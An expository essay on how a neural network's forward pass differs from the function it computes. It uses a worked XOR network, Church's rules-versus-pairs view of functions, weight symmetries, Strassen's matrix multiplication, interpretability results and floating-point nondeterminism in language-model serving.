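# A neural network's algorithm and the function it computes: which of them is known

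## The operations a network performs and the function they compute

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Many of these steps multiply or add numbers called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the program's outputs on a collection of examples are close to the outputs its builders want. Image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots are neural networks, and the language models can have hundreds of billions of weights.

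One can describe a trained network by its forward pass, the sequence of arithmetic operations that turns an input into an output, or by the function it computes, the pairing of every possible input with the network's output for it. People often assume that whoever has the operations also knows the function, because the weights are stored in a file and each operation is simple arithmetic. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) firmly defend the premise that the operations are known, holding in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that networks are known mechanisms because people designed and built them. Whether knowing the operations amounts to knowing the function depends on what it takes to know a function.

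### A network small enough to work by hand

A network is built from units. As the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) explains, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Training sets both the weights and the biases, and the word "weights" usually covers both. A very common choice for the non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: relu(z) = max(z, 0). Stacking units would be pointless without a non-linear function, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

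A network's units are arranged in layers. In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, each layer passes its results to the next, never back to an earlier one. The forward pass computes the value of each unit in the first layer from the input numbers, then uses those values to compute the second layer, and so on until the last layer produces the output.

Take a network with two inputs, two units in the middle (the "hidden" layer) and one output unit that does without ReLU:

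f(x1, x2) = relu(x1 + x2) − 2 relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

The network has nine parameters. The four connections from the inputs all have weight 1, the two hidden units have biases 0 and −1, and the output unit has weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0. Running it on the four possible pairs of bits takes a minute.

| Input (x1, x2) | relu(x1 + x2) | relu(x1 + x2 − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
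| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is exclusive-or, the logical operation whose result is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It is a famous example because Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the type they studied cannot compute it. Jurafsky and Martin explain that such a unit separates its inputs with a straight line, and no straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. The hidden layer makes this separation possible by mapping (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same pair of hidden values.

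This network computes exclusive-or on the domain of the four pairs of bits, where a domain is the set of inputs being considered. Its operations also accept any other pair of real numbers, and on that larger domain the network does not compute exclusive-or. For (0.5, 0.5), the hidden values are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. For (3, 0), they are 3 and 2, and the output is 3 − 4 = −1. Exclusive-or is not defined for either input, and −1 is not a truth value.

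Jurafsky and Martin print almost the same network, but their output unit also applies ReLU. Their version gives the same four answers on bits, but at (3, 0) it gives 0 instead of −1. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, leaves ReLU off the outputs because a network with ReLU there can never output a negative number. The two networks agree on bits but not on all real numbers, so we can't say whether they compute the same function without specifying a domain.

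For a network this small, one can work out the output for every pair of real numbers. The output depends only on the sum s = x1 + x2. If s is zero or less, both hidden units give 0 and so does the network. If s is between 0 and 1, the first hidden unit gives s, the second gives 0, and the output is s. If s is greater than 1, the hidden units give s and s − 1, and the output is s − 2(s − 1), which is 2 − s. Anyone who has followed these three cases knows the whole function, ignoring the rounding that real computers do. The function can therefore sometimes be derived from the operations, but knowing the operations is not enough without the derivation. This derivation was short because each of the two ReLU units either passes its sum on or gives zero, which leaves few combinations to check.

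### Functions as rules and functions as sets of pairs

The word "function" has long had two meanings, whose history Taylor traces in *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*. In 1748 Euler took a function to be a formula built from arithmetical operations and others such as the logarithm, and most of his successors thought of functions this way until about 1900. In 1829 Dirichlet proposed that a function is a set of input-output pairs with exactly one output for each input. Mathematicians thought this definition far too general to be useful until about 1870, but twentieth-century students learned it as the standard one. By this definition, exclusive-or on bits is just the set {((0,0),0), ((0,1),1), ((1,0),1), ((1,1),0)}.

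In *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion* (1941), the logician Alonzo Church returned to the older idea of a function as "a rule of correspondence" by which, given one thing, one may obtain another. This definition leaves open when two functions are the same, and Church offered two criteria. Under the first, two functions are identical if they have the same domain and the same value for every argument in it. Church called these functions in extension. Under the second, two functions can differ because their rules differ in meaning, even if the rules always yield the same result. He called these functions in intension.

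*The Lambda Calculus* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a rule that adds 1 to a number with a rule that adds 2 and then subtracts 1. The two rules are the same function in extension, but plausibly two different functions in intension because they prescribe different steps. Likewise, the three-case description of the small network (0, then s, then 2 − s) is a different rule from its forward pass but gives the same value for every input.

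Church admitted that "difference in meaning" is vague. He thought one could make it exact in various ways, so that there are many notions of a function in intension, some stricter than others. The same freedom exists with networks. One person might count two forward passes as different whenever a single weight differs, another only when the number of steps does. There is no such latitude with functions in extension: once the domain is fixed, either all the values agree or they do not. (Philosophers of language use "intensional" in another sense, for sameness across all possible worlds. By that test adding 1 and adding 2 then subtracting 1 come out the same, since arithmetic does not vary between worlds. Church's sense is the relevant one for programs.)

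In these terms, the forward pass is a rule, and the computed function is a function in extension on a stated domain. Church also reversed the usual order of definition, starting with the rule and letting the range of arguments be whatever the rule applies to. This order suits networks well. On that view, the small network's range of arguments is all pairs of real numbers, and its users add the restriction to bits.

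As Taylor says, evaluating the rule produces the input-output pairs, but we can't tell from the pairs which of the algorithms for that function produced them. Evaluation also produces only one pair at a time, which matters a great deal for a large network.

### Why the table does not scale

Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so running a network on each of them reveals the whole function it computes. A language model takes a sequence of tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its forward pass scores each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the input has 1,000 positions, each position can hold any of 10^5 tokens independently of the others, so there are (10^5)^1000, or 10^5000, possible inputs. Including shorter inputs increases the total by only about one part in a hundred thousand.

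Tabulating a network's output for every possible input becomes infeasible long before inputs reach 1,000 tokens. There are already 10^15 possible inputs of three tokens. A machine that ran 10^18 forward passes every second for ten billion years would complete roughly 3 × 10^35, enough to tabulate every input of seven tokens but not every input of eight. Many models now in use accept far more than 1,000 tokens.

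This count rules out knowing the function by listing it, but not by other means. Three lines of algebra dealt with all of the small network's real-valued inputs, even though there are infinitely many. Knowing a function requires that it be surveyable, meaning small enough or orderly enough for the people who want to know it to take it in or check it completely. Exclusive-or on bits is surveyable because it is small, and the small network's function on real numbers is surveyable because it is orderly. A language model's function is certainly not small, and counting its inputs can't show how orderly it is or in which respects.

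### Questions about one input and questions about all

A pointwise question concerns the output on one given input, and it can be answered by running the network. A global question concerns all inputs at once, such as whether any input leads to a certain output. Grohe makes much the same distinction when he speaks of a model's global behaviour, meaning its behaviour on every input rather than on a specific one.

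In an earlier paper, *Query languages for neural networks*, Grohe, Standke, Steegmans and colleagues (2024) explain the difference with a salary database. A user can look up what Anne earns, but can also ask how many people earn less than Anne, or whether any two employees earn the same. The researchers want to be able to ask networks these richer questions too. One of their examples is robustness: given an input a, is it true for every x within distance ε of a that f(x) differs from f(a) by less than δ? This question mentions a particular input but covers all of that input's neighbours, so it is a global question on a smaller domain.

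For the small network, "what is f(3, 0)?" is a pointwise question and "does any pair of real numbers give an output above 1?" is a global one. The three cases show that the answer to the global question is no. Running the network on a million pairs would not have established this, because infinitely many pairs would remain. A single run can still show that something happens somewhere in the domain, as the run on (3, 0) proves that the network sometimes gives a negative output. Showing that something never happens takes either a complete search or an argument.

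Research on explaining models uses the terms "local" and "global", which sound similar to this pair but do not match it. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call an explanation local if it concerns the model's decision on one input, and global if it applies to any input. A local question in this sense is generally not a pointwise one, because the answer also depends on the model's outputs for other inputs. For example, one kind of local explanation, the sufficient reason, is a set of input features that guarantees the decision whatever values the remaining features take. Exclusive-or outputs 1 at (1, 0), but x1 = 1 is not a sufficient reason for that output, because the output at (1, 1) is 0. With n binary features of which k stay fixed, there are 2^(n−k) inputs to consider.

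### The function computed and the function wanted

Saying that a network "recognises animals" or "translates French" describes what its builders trained it to do, which may differ from the function it computes. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the training data in supervised learning as instances with their labels, such as pictures of animals with the animals' names. The network's architecture, its arrangement of units and connections, determines a class of functions, one for each setting of the weights. Training picks one function from this class, and that is the function the network computes.

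The target function is the pairing of inputs with correct outputs that training was meant to approximate. The computed function can differ from it by giving a wrong output, as when a classifier labels a photograph of a wolf "dog", or by giving an output where the target has none. An animal classifier shown a picture of random static will return the name of an animal unless its builders provided for a refusal, just as the small network returns −1 for (3, 0) although exclusive-or is not defined there. Guest and colleagues mean the target function when they say that people know the function that networks "are asked to approximate". People can know the target function without knowing how closely the computed function follows it away from the training examples. Often the builders know the target only through examples, since nobody can write down the correct label for every possible photograph.

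In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan discusses theories in cognitive science that explain an ability by naming the mathematical function behind it. On one such theory, a person reaching for a visible object computes the displacement from the hand to the object, which is vector subtraction. This describes the function briefly, but the neural operations that carry it out still have to be found. With a trained network, by contrast, researchers have a full record of the operations but lack a short description of the function.

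Two questions remain. Which do we know exactly, the forward pass or the function it computes, and what must we specify to justify saying "exactly"? And how much can we infer about one from the other, in particular about the outputs on untested inputs from the weights?

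## One function, many algorithms

Even a complete list of a function's values does not fix the algorithm that produces them. The exclusive-or network f adds its two inputs before applying ReLU. Another network subtracts them instead:

g(x1, x2) = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

At most one of the two terms is above zero, so g outputs the distance between the inputs, |x1 − x2|. On the four pairs of bits it outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0, as f does, so f and g are two algorithms for the same function on bits. They compute different functions on all pairs of real numbers, because at (0.5, 0.5) g outputs 0 and f outputs 1.

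Ordinary training also produces networks that agree on binary inputs but differ on other inputs. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden ReLU units on exclusive-or from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions. All six solve the task, but they belong to two families that compute different functions over the plane.

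### Changing the weights without changing the function

Some changes to f preserve its output for every pair of real numbers. One is to swap the two hidden units, together with their connections, so that the output unit adds the same two terms in the other order. Another is to rescale a hidden unit, which works because relu(cz) = c relu(z) for any positive c. Multiplying the second hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes it compute relu(10x1 + 10x2 − 10). Dividing its outgoing weight by 10, from −2 to −0.2, then restores the network's original output, apart from rounding.

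*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines changes of this type as transformations of the weights that leave the network's output unchanged for every possible input. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that the d hidden units in a layer can be ordered in d! ways and that each unit's scaling factor can be chosen independently. Each scaling factor can be any positive number, and for 1,000 units the number of orderings has 2,568 digits. Theiss and colleagues list further changes that alter the size of the network, such as copying a hidden unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the copies, or adding a group of units whose contributions cancel out.

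These changes can greatly alter a network's internal values. Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by measuring within each how similar the internal responses to different inputs are. In f, the input (0, 1) gives the hidden values (1, 0), and (1, 1) gives (2, 1). The cosine of the angle between these two vectors, a common measure of similarity, is 0.89. Scaling the second unit up by 10 changes the vectors to (1, 0) and (2, 10) and lowers the cosine to 0.20. Someone comparing hidden values would conclude that the network no longer treats the two inputs as similar, even though it still computes the same function.

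Theiss and colleagues prove that adding and rescaling units can make a network's pattern of similarities match almost any reference pattern, or almost its exact opposite, without changing any output. This holds when there are few test inputs compared with the number of values in each input, as is common with images. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the function determines a single pattern if one always picks the version of the network with the smallest sum of squared weights.

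### Matrix multiplication

Different algorithms can compute the same function. Neural networks are a recent example, but mathematicians have long known this from matrix multiplication, which also makes up most of the arithmetic in a network's forward pass. The product of two n-by-n matrices A and B is another n-by-n matrix, whose entry in row i and column k is the sum of a_ij × b_jk over all j. This definition has not changed since the nineteenth century, and it determines the output for every input.

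In *Fast matrix multiplication*, Filmus (2017) defines a program as a list of instructions, each of which loads an input, loads a constant, or adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier results. Any such program computes the matrix product if, for every i and k, one of its variables always equals the required sum.

The schoolbook method follows the definition. For 2-by-2 matrices it takes eight multiplications, and for n-by-n matrices n³. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum, and found a way to do it with seven:

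| The seven products | The four entries of the result |
|---|---|
| m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22) | c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7 |
| m2 = (a21 + a22) b11 | c12 = m3 + m5 |
| m3 = a11 (b12 − b22) | c21 = m2 + m4 |
| m4 = a22 (b21 − b11) | c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6 |
| m5 = (a11 + a12) b22 | |
| m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12) | |
| m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22) | |

The entry c12 is m3 + m5, which expands to a11b12 − a11b22 + a11b22 + a12b22. The middle terms cancel, leaving a11b12 + a12b22, as the definition requires. The other three entries work out in the same way. Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method needs four, so it offers little advantage for a single pair of 2-by-2 matrices.

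The gain comes from applying the formulas repeatedly. They keep every a to the left of every b, so they still hold when each a and b is itself a matrix. To multiply two large matrices, one can cut each into four blocks, apply the formulas to the blocks, and compute each of the seven smaller products the same way. For matrices with 1,024 rows, ten rounds take 7^10 multiplications, about 282 million, while the schoolbook method takes 8^10, about 1.07 billion. For n × n matrices, the number of operations grows as n^2.81 instead of n³.

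The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that algorithms can reach, or approach arbitrarily closely, in the number of operations they use to multiply two n × n matrices. Decades of work after Strassen brought the best known bound down to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4. The proof showed that faster algorithms exist but did not construct one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, then did so explicitly. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are so large that it would save time only on matrices far larger than anyone will ever multiply.

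In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can do better, which puts the exponent at exactly 9/4. OpenAI says it has formalised this result in Lean, a program that checks proofs (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The paper also gives a bound for each fixed size, which the Lean version does not cover: multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, or about 3 million when n is 1,024. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2. They knew the function completely, but could not tell from that how few operations were needed to compute it.

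### Two changes inside language models

Engineers regularly replace a language model's algorithm while keeping its idealised function, which is the function its equations define in exact real arithmetic. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value, at each position in the text. An operation called attention gives later positions a weighted average of the values. A value gets more weight the better its key matches the later position's query.

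A language model writes one token at a time. The most direct program reruns the forward pass over the whole text for each new token. In models where each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions, a new token cannot change the earlier keys and values, so a program with key-value caching stores them and processes only the newest position. To process 1,000 tokens one at a time, the direct program handles 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 positions, and the caching program handles 1,000.

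*FlashAttention* (Dao et al., 2022) changes the order in which attention computes its average. If s_i is the match score of position i and v_i is its value, attention computes the sum of e^(s_i) v_i divided by the sum of e^(s_i). The usual program writes a table of scores for every pair of positions to the graphics chip's main memory and reads it back, which is slow. FlashAttention goes through the positions in blocks and keeps running totals for both sums, rescaling them to prevent overflow, so it never stores the full table in main memory. The result is the same in exact arithmetic, though on real hardware the last digits can differ.

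### Extensional and intensional properties

A property of a program is extensional if every program that computes the same function on the stated domain shares it, and intensional if two such programs can differ in it. One can test which kind of property a claim about a network concerns by asking whether the claim would still be true if an equivalent program replaced the network. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to weights, treating a quantity that changes when the function does not as a property of the particular weights rather than the learned function.

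One replacement that makes the claim false is enough to show that the property is intensional. Showing that it is extensional takes an argument that the claim depends only on inputs and outputs, because even a thousand replacements that leave the claim true would not rule out one that makes it false.

| Property | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a fixed test set | Extensional | It depends only on the outputs for those inputs and their correct labels |
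| Whether any input leads to a certain output | Extensional | It depends only on the input-output pairs |
| Running time and memory use | Intensional | Key-value caching changes both |
| Number of weights | Intensional | Copying a hidden unit increases it |
| Similarity of the hidden values for two inputs | Intensional | Scaling a hidden unit changes it |
| Effect of editing an internal activation | Intensional | It depends on how the network divides the work between units |
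| Fewest multiplications any algorithm for the function needs | Extensional | It concerns all the programs for the function together |

The last row is easy to misclassify. The number of multiplications Strassen's program performs is an intensional property of that program, but a lower bound such as n^(9/4)/2 applies to every program that multiplies matrices, so it is a claim about the function.

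Editing activations, the values of internal units during a run, can distinguish networks that compute the same function. A researcher edits an activation by fixing it at a chosen number and letting the rest of the forward pass proceed as usual. When f runs on the input (1, 0), its first hidden unit has the value 1, its second has 0, and the output is 1. Setting the first unit to zero changes the output to 0. Splitting that unit into two copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.5, gives a new network that computes the same function as f for all real inputs. But setting one of the copies to zero on the input (1, 0) changes the output only to 0.5.

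The classification depends on what counts as an input. If a researcher treats the edit as part of the input, f and its split version compute different functions on this larger domain. In everyday use, where people supply text and see text, "this model never prints the password" is an extensional claim, while "this model decided on its answer before writing out its reasons" is intensional.

### Weak and strong equivalence

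Cognitive science has a version of this distinction. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn asked when a computer program counts as a model of how a person thinks. A program is weakly equivalent to the person if it produces the same outputs for the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires it to use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Pylyshyn thought psychology needs strong equivalence, because a program can match a person's answers while using a different algorithm.

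Outputs alone cannot establish strong equivalence, but timing can provide evidence. Consider two methods for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive integers. One repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. The other repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Both give 6 for 48 and 18, the first after three divisions and the second after four subtractions. For 1,000 and 1, the first method needs one division, while the second needs 999 subtractions. Someone who saw only the answers and the time taken could make a good guess at which method was running. The guess would still depend on assumptions about the machine, since a program could use division and then delay its answer.

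Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case of weak equivalence. Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's replies make sense. Each time a person types something, the machine looks up a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types its next line. Its replies are as good as an intelligent person's, but Block concluded that the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that intelligence therefore depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

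Nobody could build such a table, for the same reason that nobody can tabulate a language model. Block argued that this does not matter if the question is what intelligence means, because a definition must also be correct for merely possible cases. A behaviourist can still accept the case and call the machine intelligent, which treats intelligence as an extensional property. Someone who doesn't share the intuition that looking up replies involves no intelligence won't be persuaded by the argument. But both sides can agree that the table and the person produce their replies in very different ways.

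### When two programs express one algorithm

Strong equivalence assumes that we can tell when two programs use the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore asked for an exact definition of when they do, in a list of problems he considered "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that there is no such definition. It would have to sort programs into groups, one for each algorithm, and they give several reasons why no sorting matches the way people use the word "algorithm".

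Competent people disagree about whether two methods are the same algorithm, even for finding the greatest common divisor. Euclid's version uses subtraction, but most mathematicians use the name "Euclidean algorithm" for the version with division, which suggests that they count the two as one algorithm. Yet the subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who has not learned to divide can use it. Writing both in a very simple programming language does not settle whether they are the same, because if the language has no division, the programmer may have to build it out of repeated subtraction, and the two versions can turn into the same program.

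Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on one's purpose. Blass and colleagues describe two ways of feeding the output of one program into another. The first stores the whole intermediate result, which is fast but takes a lot of memory. The second recomputes each character of that result when it is needed, which saves memory but takes much longer. Someone with a tight memory limit will call these different algorithms, while someone with plenty of memory may consider the difference an implementation detail.

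Their examples of gradual change are a problem even for one person with one purpose. A teacher can sort a pile of exams by dividing it into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the sorted stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Increasing the stack size from 20 to 21 hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but enough such increases lead from one textbook method to the other. If each increase preserves the algorithm, then mergesort and insertion sort are the same algorithm, which almost nobody believes.

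Others have proposed exact criteria anyway. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps a program goes through, and counts two differently written programs for the identity function on truth values as one algorithm. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. One program is converted into another through a chain of general rewriting rules, each of which preserves the function of every program it is applied to. The distance is the length of the shortest description of the most complicated rule in the chain, using the chain that minimizes this length. Doubrovinski proves that two programs for the same function can be arbitrarily far apart by this measure, and that for functions defined on infinitely many inputs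 no program can even roughly estimate the distance.

For a trained network, we can avoid the dispute in practice by specifying which description we mean. The forward pass as written, operation by operation, is well defined whether or not anyone agrees on what "the algorithm" is. But many researchers want to know something other than this list of operations.

### The shorter procedure inside the network

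Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, look for a short procedure that a network's long series of multiplications and additions carries out. For f on bits, one candidate is "count the ones, and output 1 if there is exactly one, otherwise 0". Another is "write 1 if at least one input is 1, otherwise 0; write 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0; subtract the second number from the first".

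Both candidates fit the network's internal values. The hidden values are (0, 0) when the count is zero, (1, 0) when it is one, and (2, 1) when it is two, so they encode the count. The second hidden value is also the answer to "are both 1?", and the first minus the second is the answer to "is at least one 1?". Copying the hidden values from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) gives an output of 0, as expected under both procedures. One could say that these are a single procedure described in two ways, but whether two descriptions give the same procedure is again the question to which Blass and colleagues found no exact answer.

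Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks trained on similar logical functions and small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that many procedures could fit the same network, and that one procedure could fit different parts of it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined the method behind many such explanations. The method uses an alignment map to translate a network's internal values into the variables of a proposed procedure. The procedure passes the test if swapping values inside the network has the same effect as swapping the matching variables in the procedure.

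Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network passes this test for any procedure if the alignment map is unrestricted. In one of their tasks, a language model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". They applied the test to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got a perfect score. A plausible explanation is that different inputs produce different internal values even in an untrained network, so a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input and carry out the procedure itself. Requiring the map to be linear removes this problem, but the result then relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always do so.

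In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) began with networks whose procedures they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy gave little indication of which procedure a network used. Comparing internal values was much more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting procedures had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, but only 0.01 to the counting procedures. The experiment shows that networks with similar accuracy can use different procedures. It does not quite show this for networks that compute the same function, because networks that are 96% accurate can still make different mistakes.

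Training may narrow the possibilities more than these results suggest. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers from different random starting points to predict sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Their weights ended up almost unrelated, but in each network a 3-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional internal values was enough to do the task, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. After a linear change of coordinates, these parts matched almost perfectly across the three networks. In six language models with between 124 million and 32 billion weights, a single direction in the internal values controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb.

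The agreement was less complete for adding numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. All three networks that Schiffman trained on this task represented addition as rotation, but they used different sets of rotations. Whether they learned one procedure or three depends on whether the choice of rotations counts as part of the procedure.

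## What must be specified before either is known exactly

The weights and equations of a network completely define its idealised function but not quite its forward pass, because an equation that adds up thousands of products does not specify the order in which to add them. The order is an intensional matter for the idealised function, since it does not affect the total in exact arithmetic. But computers round numbers, so the order can change the machine function, which is the function that a particular program computes on particular hardware.

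### Rounding and the order of addition

Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the format with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but with three digits it is rounded to 1,250.

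Double-precision arithmetic, the default in many programming languages, keeps about 16 digits and loses information in the same way. Writing 1e20 for a 1 followed by 20 zeros, a computer gives these results:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The exact sum of 0.1 and 1e20 has 22 digits, so the computer rounds it to 1e20, and subtracting 1e20 then gives 0. In the other order, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added, and the result is 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab also added eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

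For the small network f from earlier, the machine function and the idealised function agree on the four pairs of bits, because every value in the forward pass is a small whole number that floating point stores exactly. They differ on the input (0.1, 0.2), where the idealised function gives 0.3 but a double-precision program gives 0.30000000000000004.

Language models usually run with far fewer digits to save memory and time. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps between two and three decimal digits, and the next number it can store after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078125. If the 1 comes earlier, each small number is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1. FP32, a 32-bit format with about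 seven digits, gives the same total both ways.

Rounding can give a network abilities that it lacks in exact arithmetic, because rounding is itself non-linear. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) reports that floating-point networks without ReLU or any other non-linear function can represent every function from floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs. In exact arithmetic, the same networks could compute only weighted sums. A theorem proved for exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the program people run.

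### From a busy server to a different word

A language model's forward pass gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The server turns the logits into probabilities and picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice, and at temperature 0 the server always takes the token with the highest score. Even at temperature 0, most services do not produce the same text every time for the same prompt.

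The cause starts with how busy the server is. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, so more traffic means larger batches. It processes each batch on a graphics chip, or GPU, which has many cores working in parallel. The programs that run on the chip, called kernels, divide the work according to batch size. When the batch is large, there is enough work for each core to carry out whole sums alone. When it is small, working this way would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals.

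Suppose a token's score is the sum of 12.3 and seven copies of 0.04, and the chip rounds each result to three digits. A single core that adds the numbers one at a time gets 12.34, rounds it to 12.3, and repeats this six more times, ending at 12.3. If two cores split the sum, one adds 12.3 and three copies of 0.04 and gets 12.3, while the other adds the remaining four copies and gets 0.16. Together they make 12.46, which rounds to 12.5. The exact total is 12.58. A rival token with a score of 12.4 would therefore rank higher only when a single core does the sum.

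The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so once the two runs choose different tokens, their inputs differ and the rest of their texts can differ greatly.

Some kernels add results from different cores in whatever order the cores finish, which is unpredictable. Many people had blamed this mechanism instead, but Thinking Machines Lab explains that the forward pass of a language model typically uses no such kernels, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) agrees that they are uncommon there. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time, but a single row gave different results when multiplied alone and as part of a batch of 2,048 rows.

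To measure the effect on text, Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The runs produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in the other 8. Both are true, but the completions continued to split after that.

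The remedy was batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For a sum over 1,000 cached positions, the usual kernel might split the sum into four pieces of 250 to keep the processor's cores busy. A batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of 256, leaving a last piece of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. The kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

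### Batches, caches and number formats

vLLM and SGLang, which many organisations use to serve models, now offer deterministic modes based on this idea. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in SGLang's standard mode, a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard ones. Their method, Detent, fixes only the values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel, and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard modes.

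Factors other than batch size also change the order of addition. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a server deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler always get bit-identical logits and the same tokens. The definition assumes that the weights, the number formats and every hardware and software feature that affects the values stay fixed. They varied the batch, the size of the pieces in which the server processes a long prompt, and whether it reuses keys and values from its cache. They also compared processing a token as part of a prompt with generating it.

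vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison with one Llama model, but with a Gemma model, every deterministic mode tested failed some comparisons of each type. In one configuration, vLLM's mode gave matching results in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of the 90 comparisons between ways of splitting the prompt. Key-value caching does not change the idealised function, but the server can still produce different logits depending on what was in its cache.

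Qin and colleagues built a server, also called Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that these variations cannot affect the logits. The server passed all 5,488 of their tests. The proof assumes that the compiler works correctly. It also doesn't show that the logits are correct, since a server that returned the same wrong logits every time would still be deterministic.

Changing the hardware and batch size can have large effects on a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One was a 7-billion-weight model trained to reason at length before answering. In BF16, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings, and the length of its answer to a given question had an average standard deviation of about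 9,200 tokens. In FP32, both figures were zero. On another mathematics test, FP32 left a standard deviation of 0.12 points in accuracy, so extra digits make flips rarer but don't rule them out.

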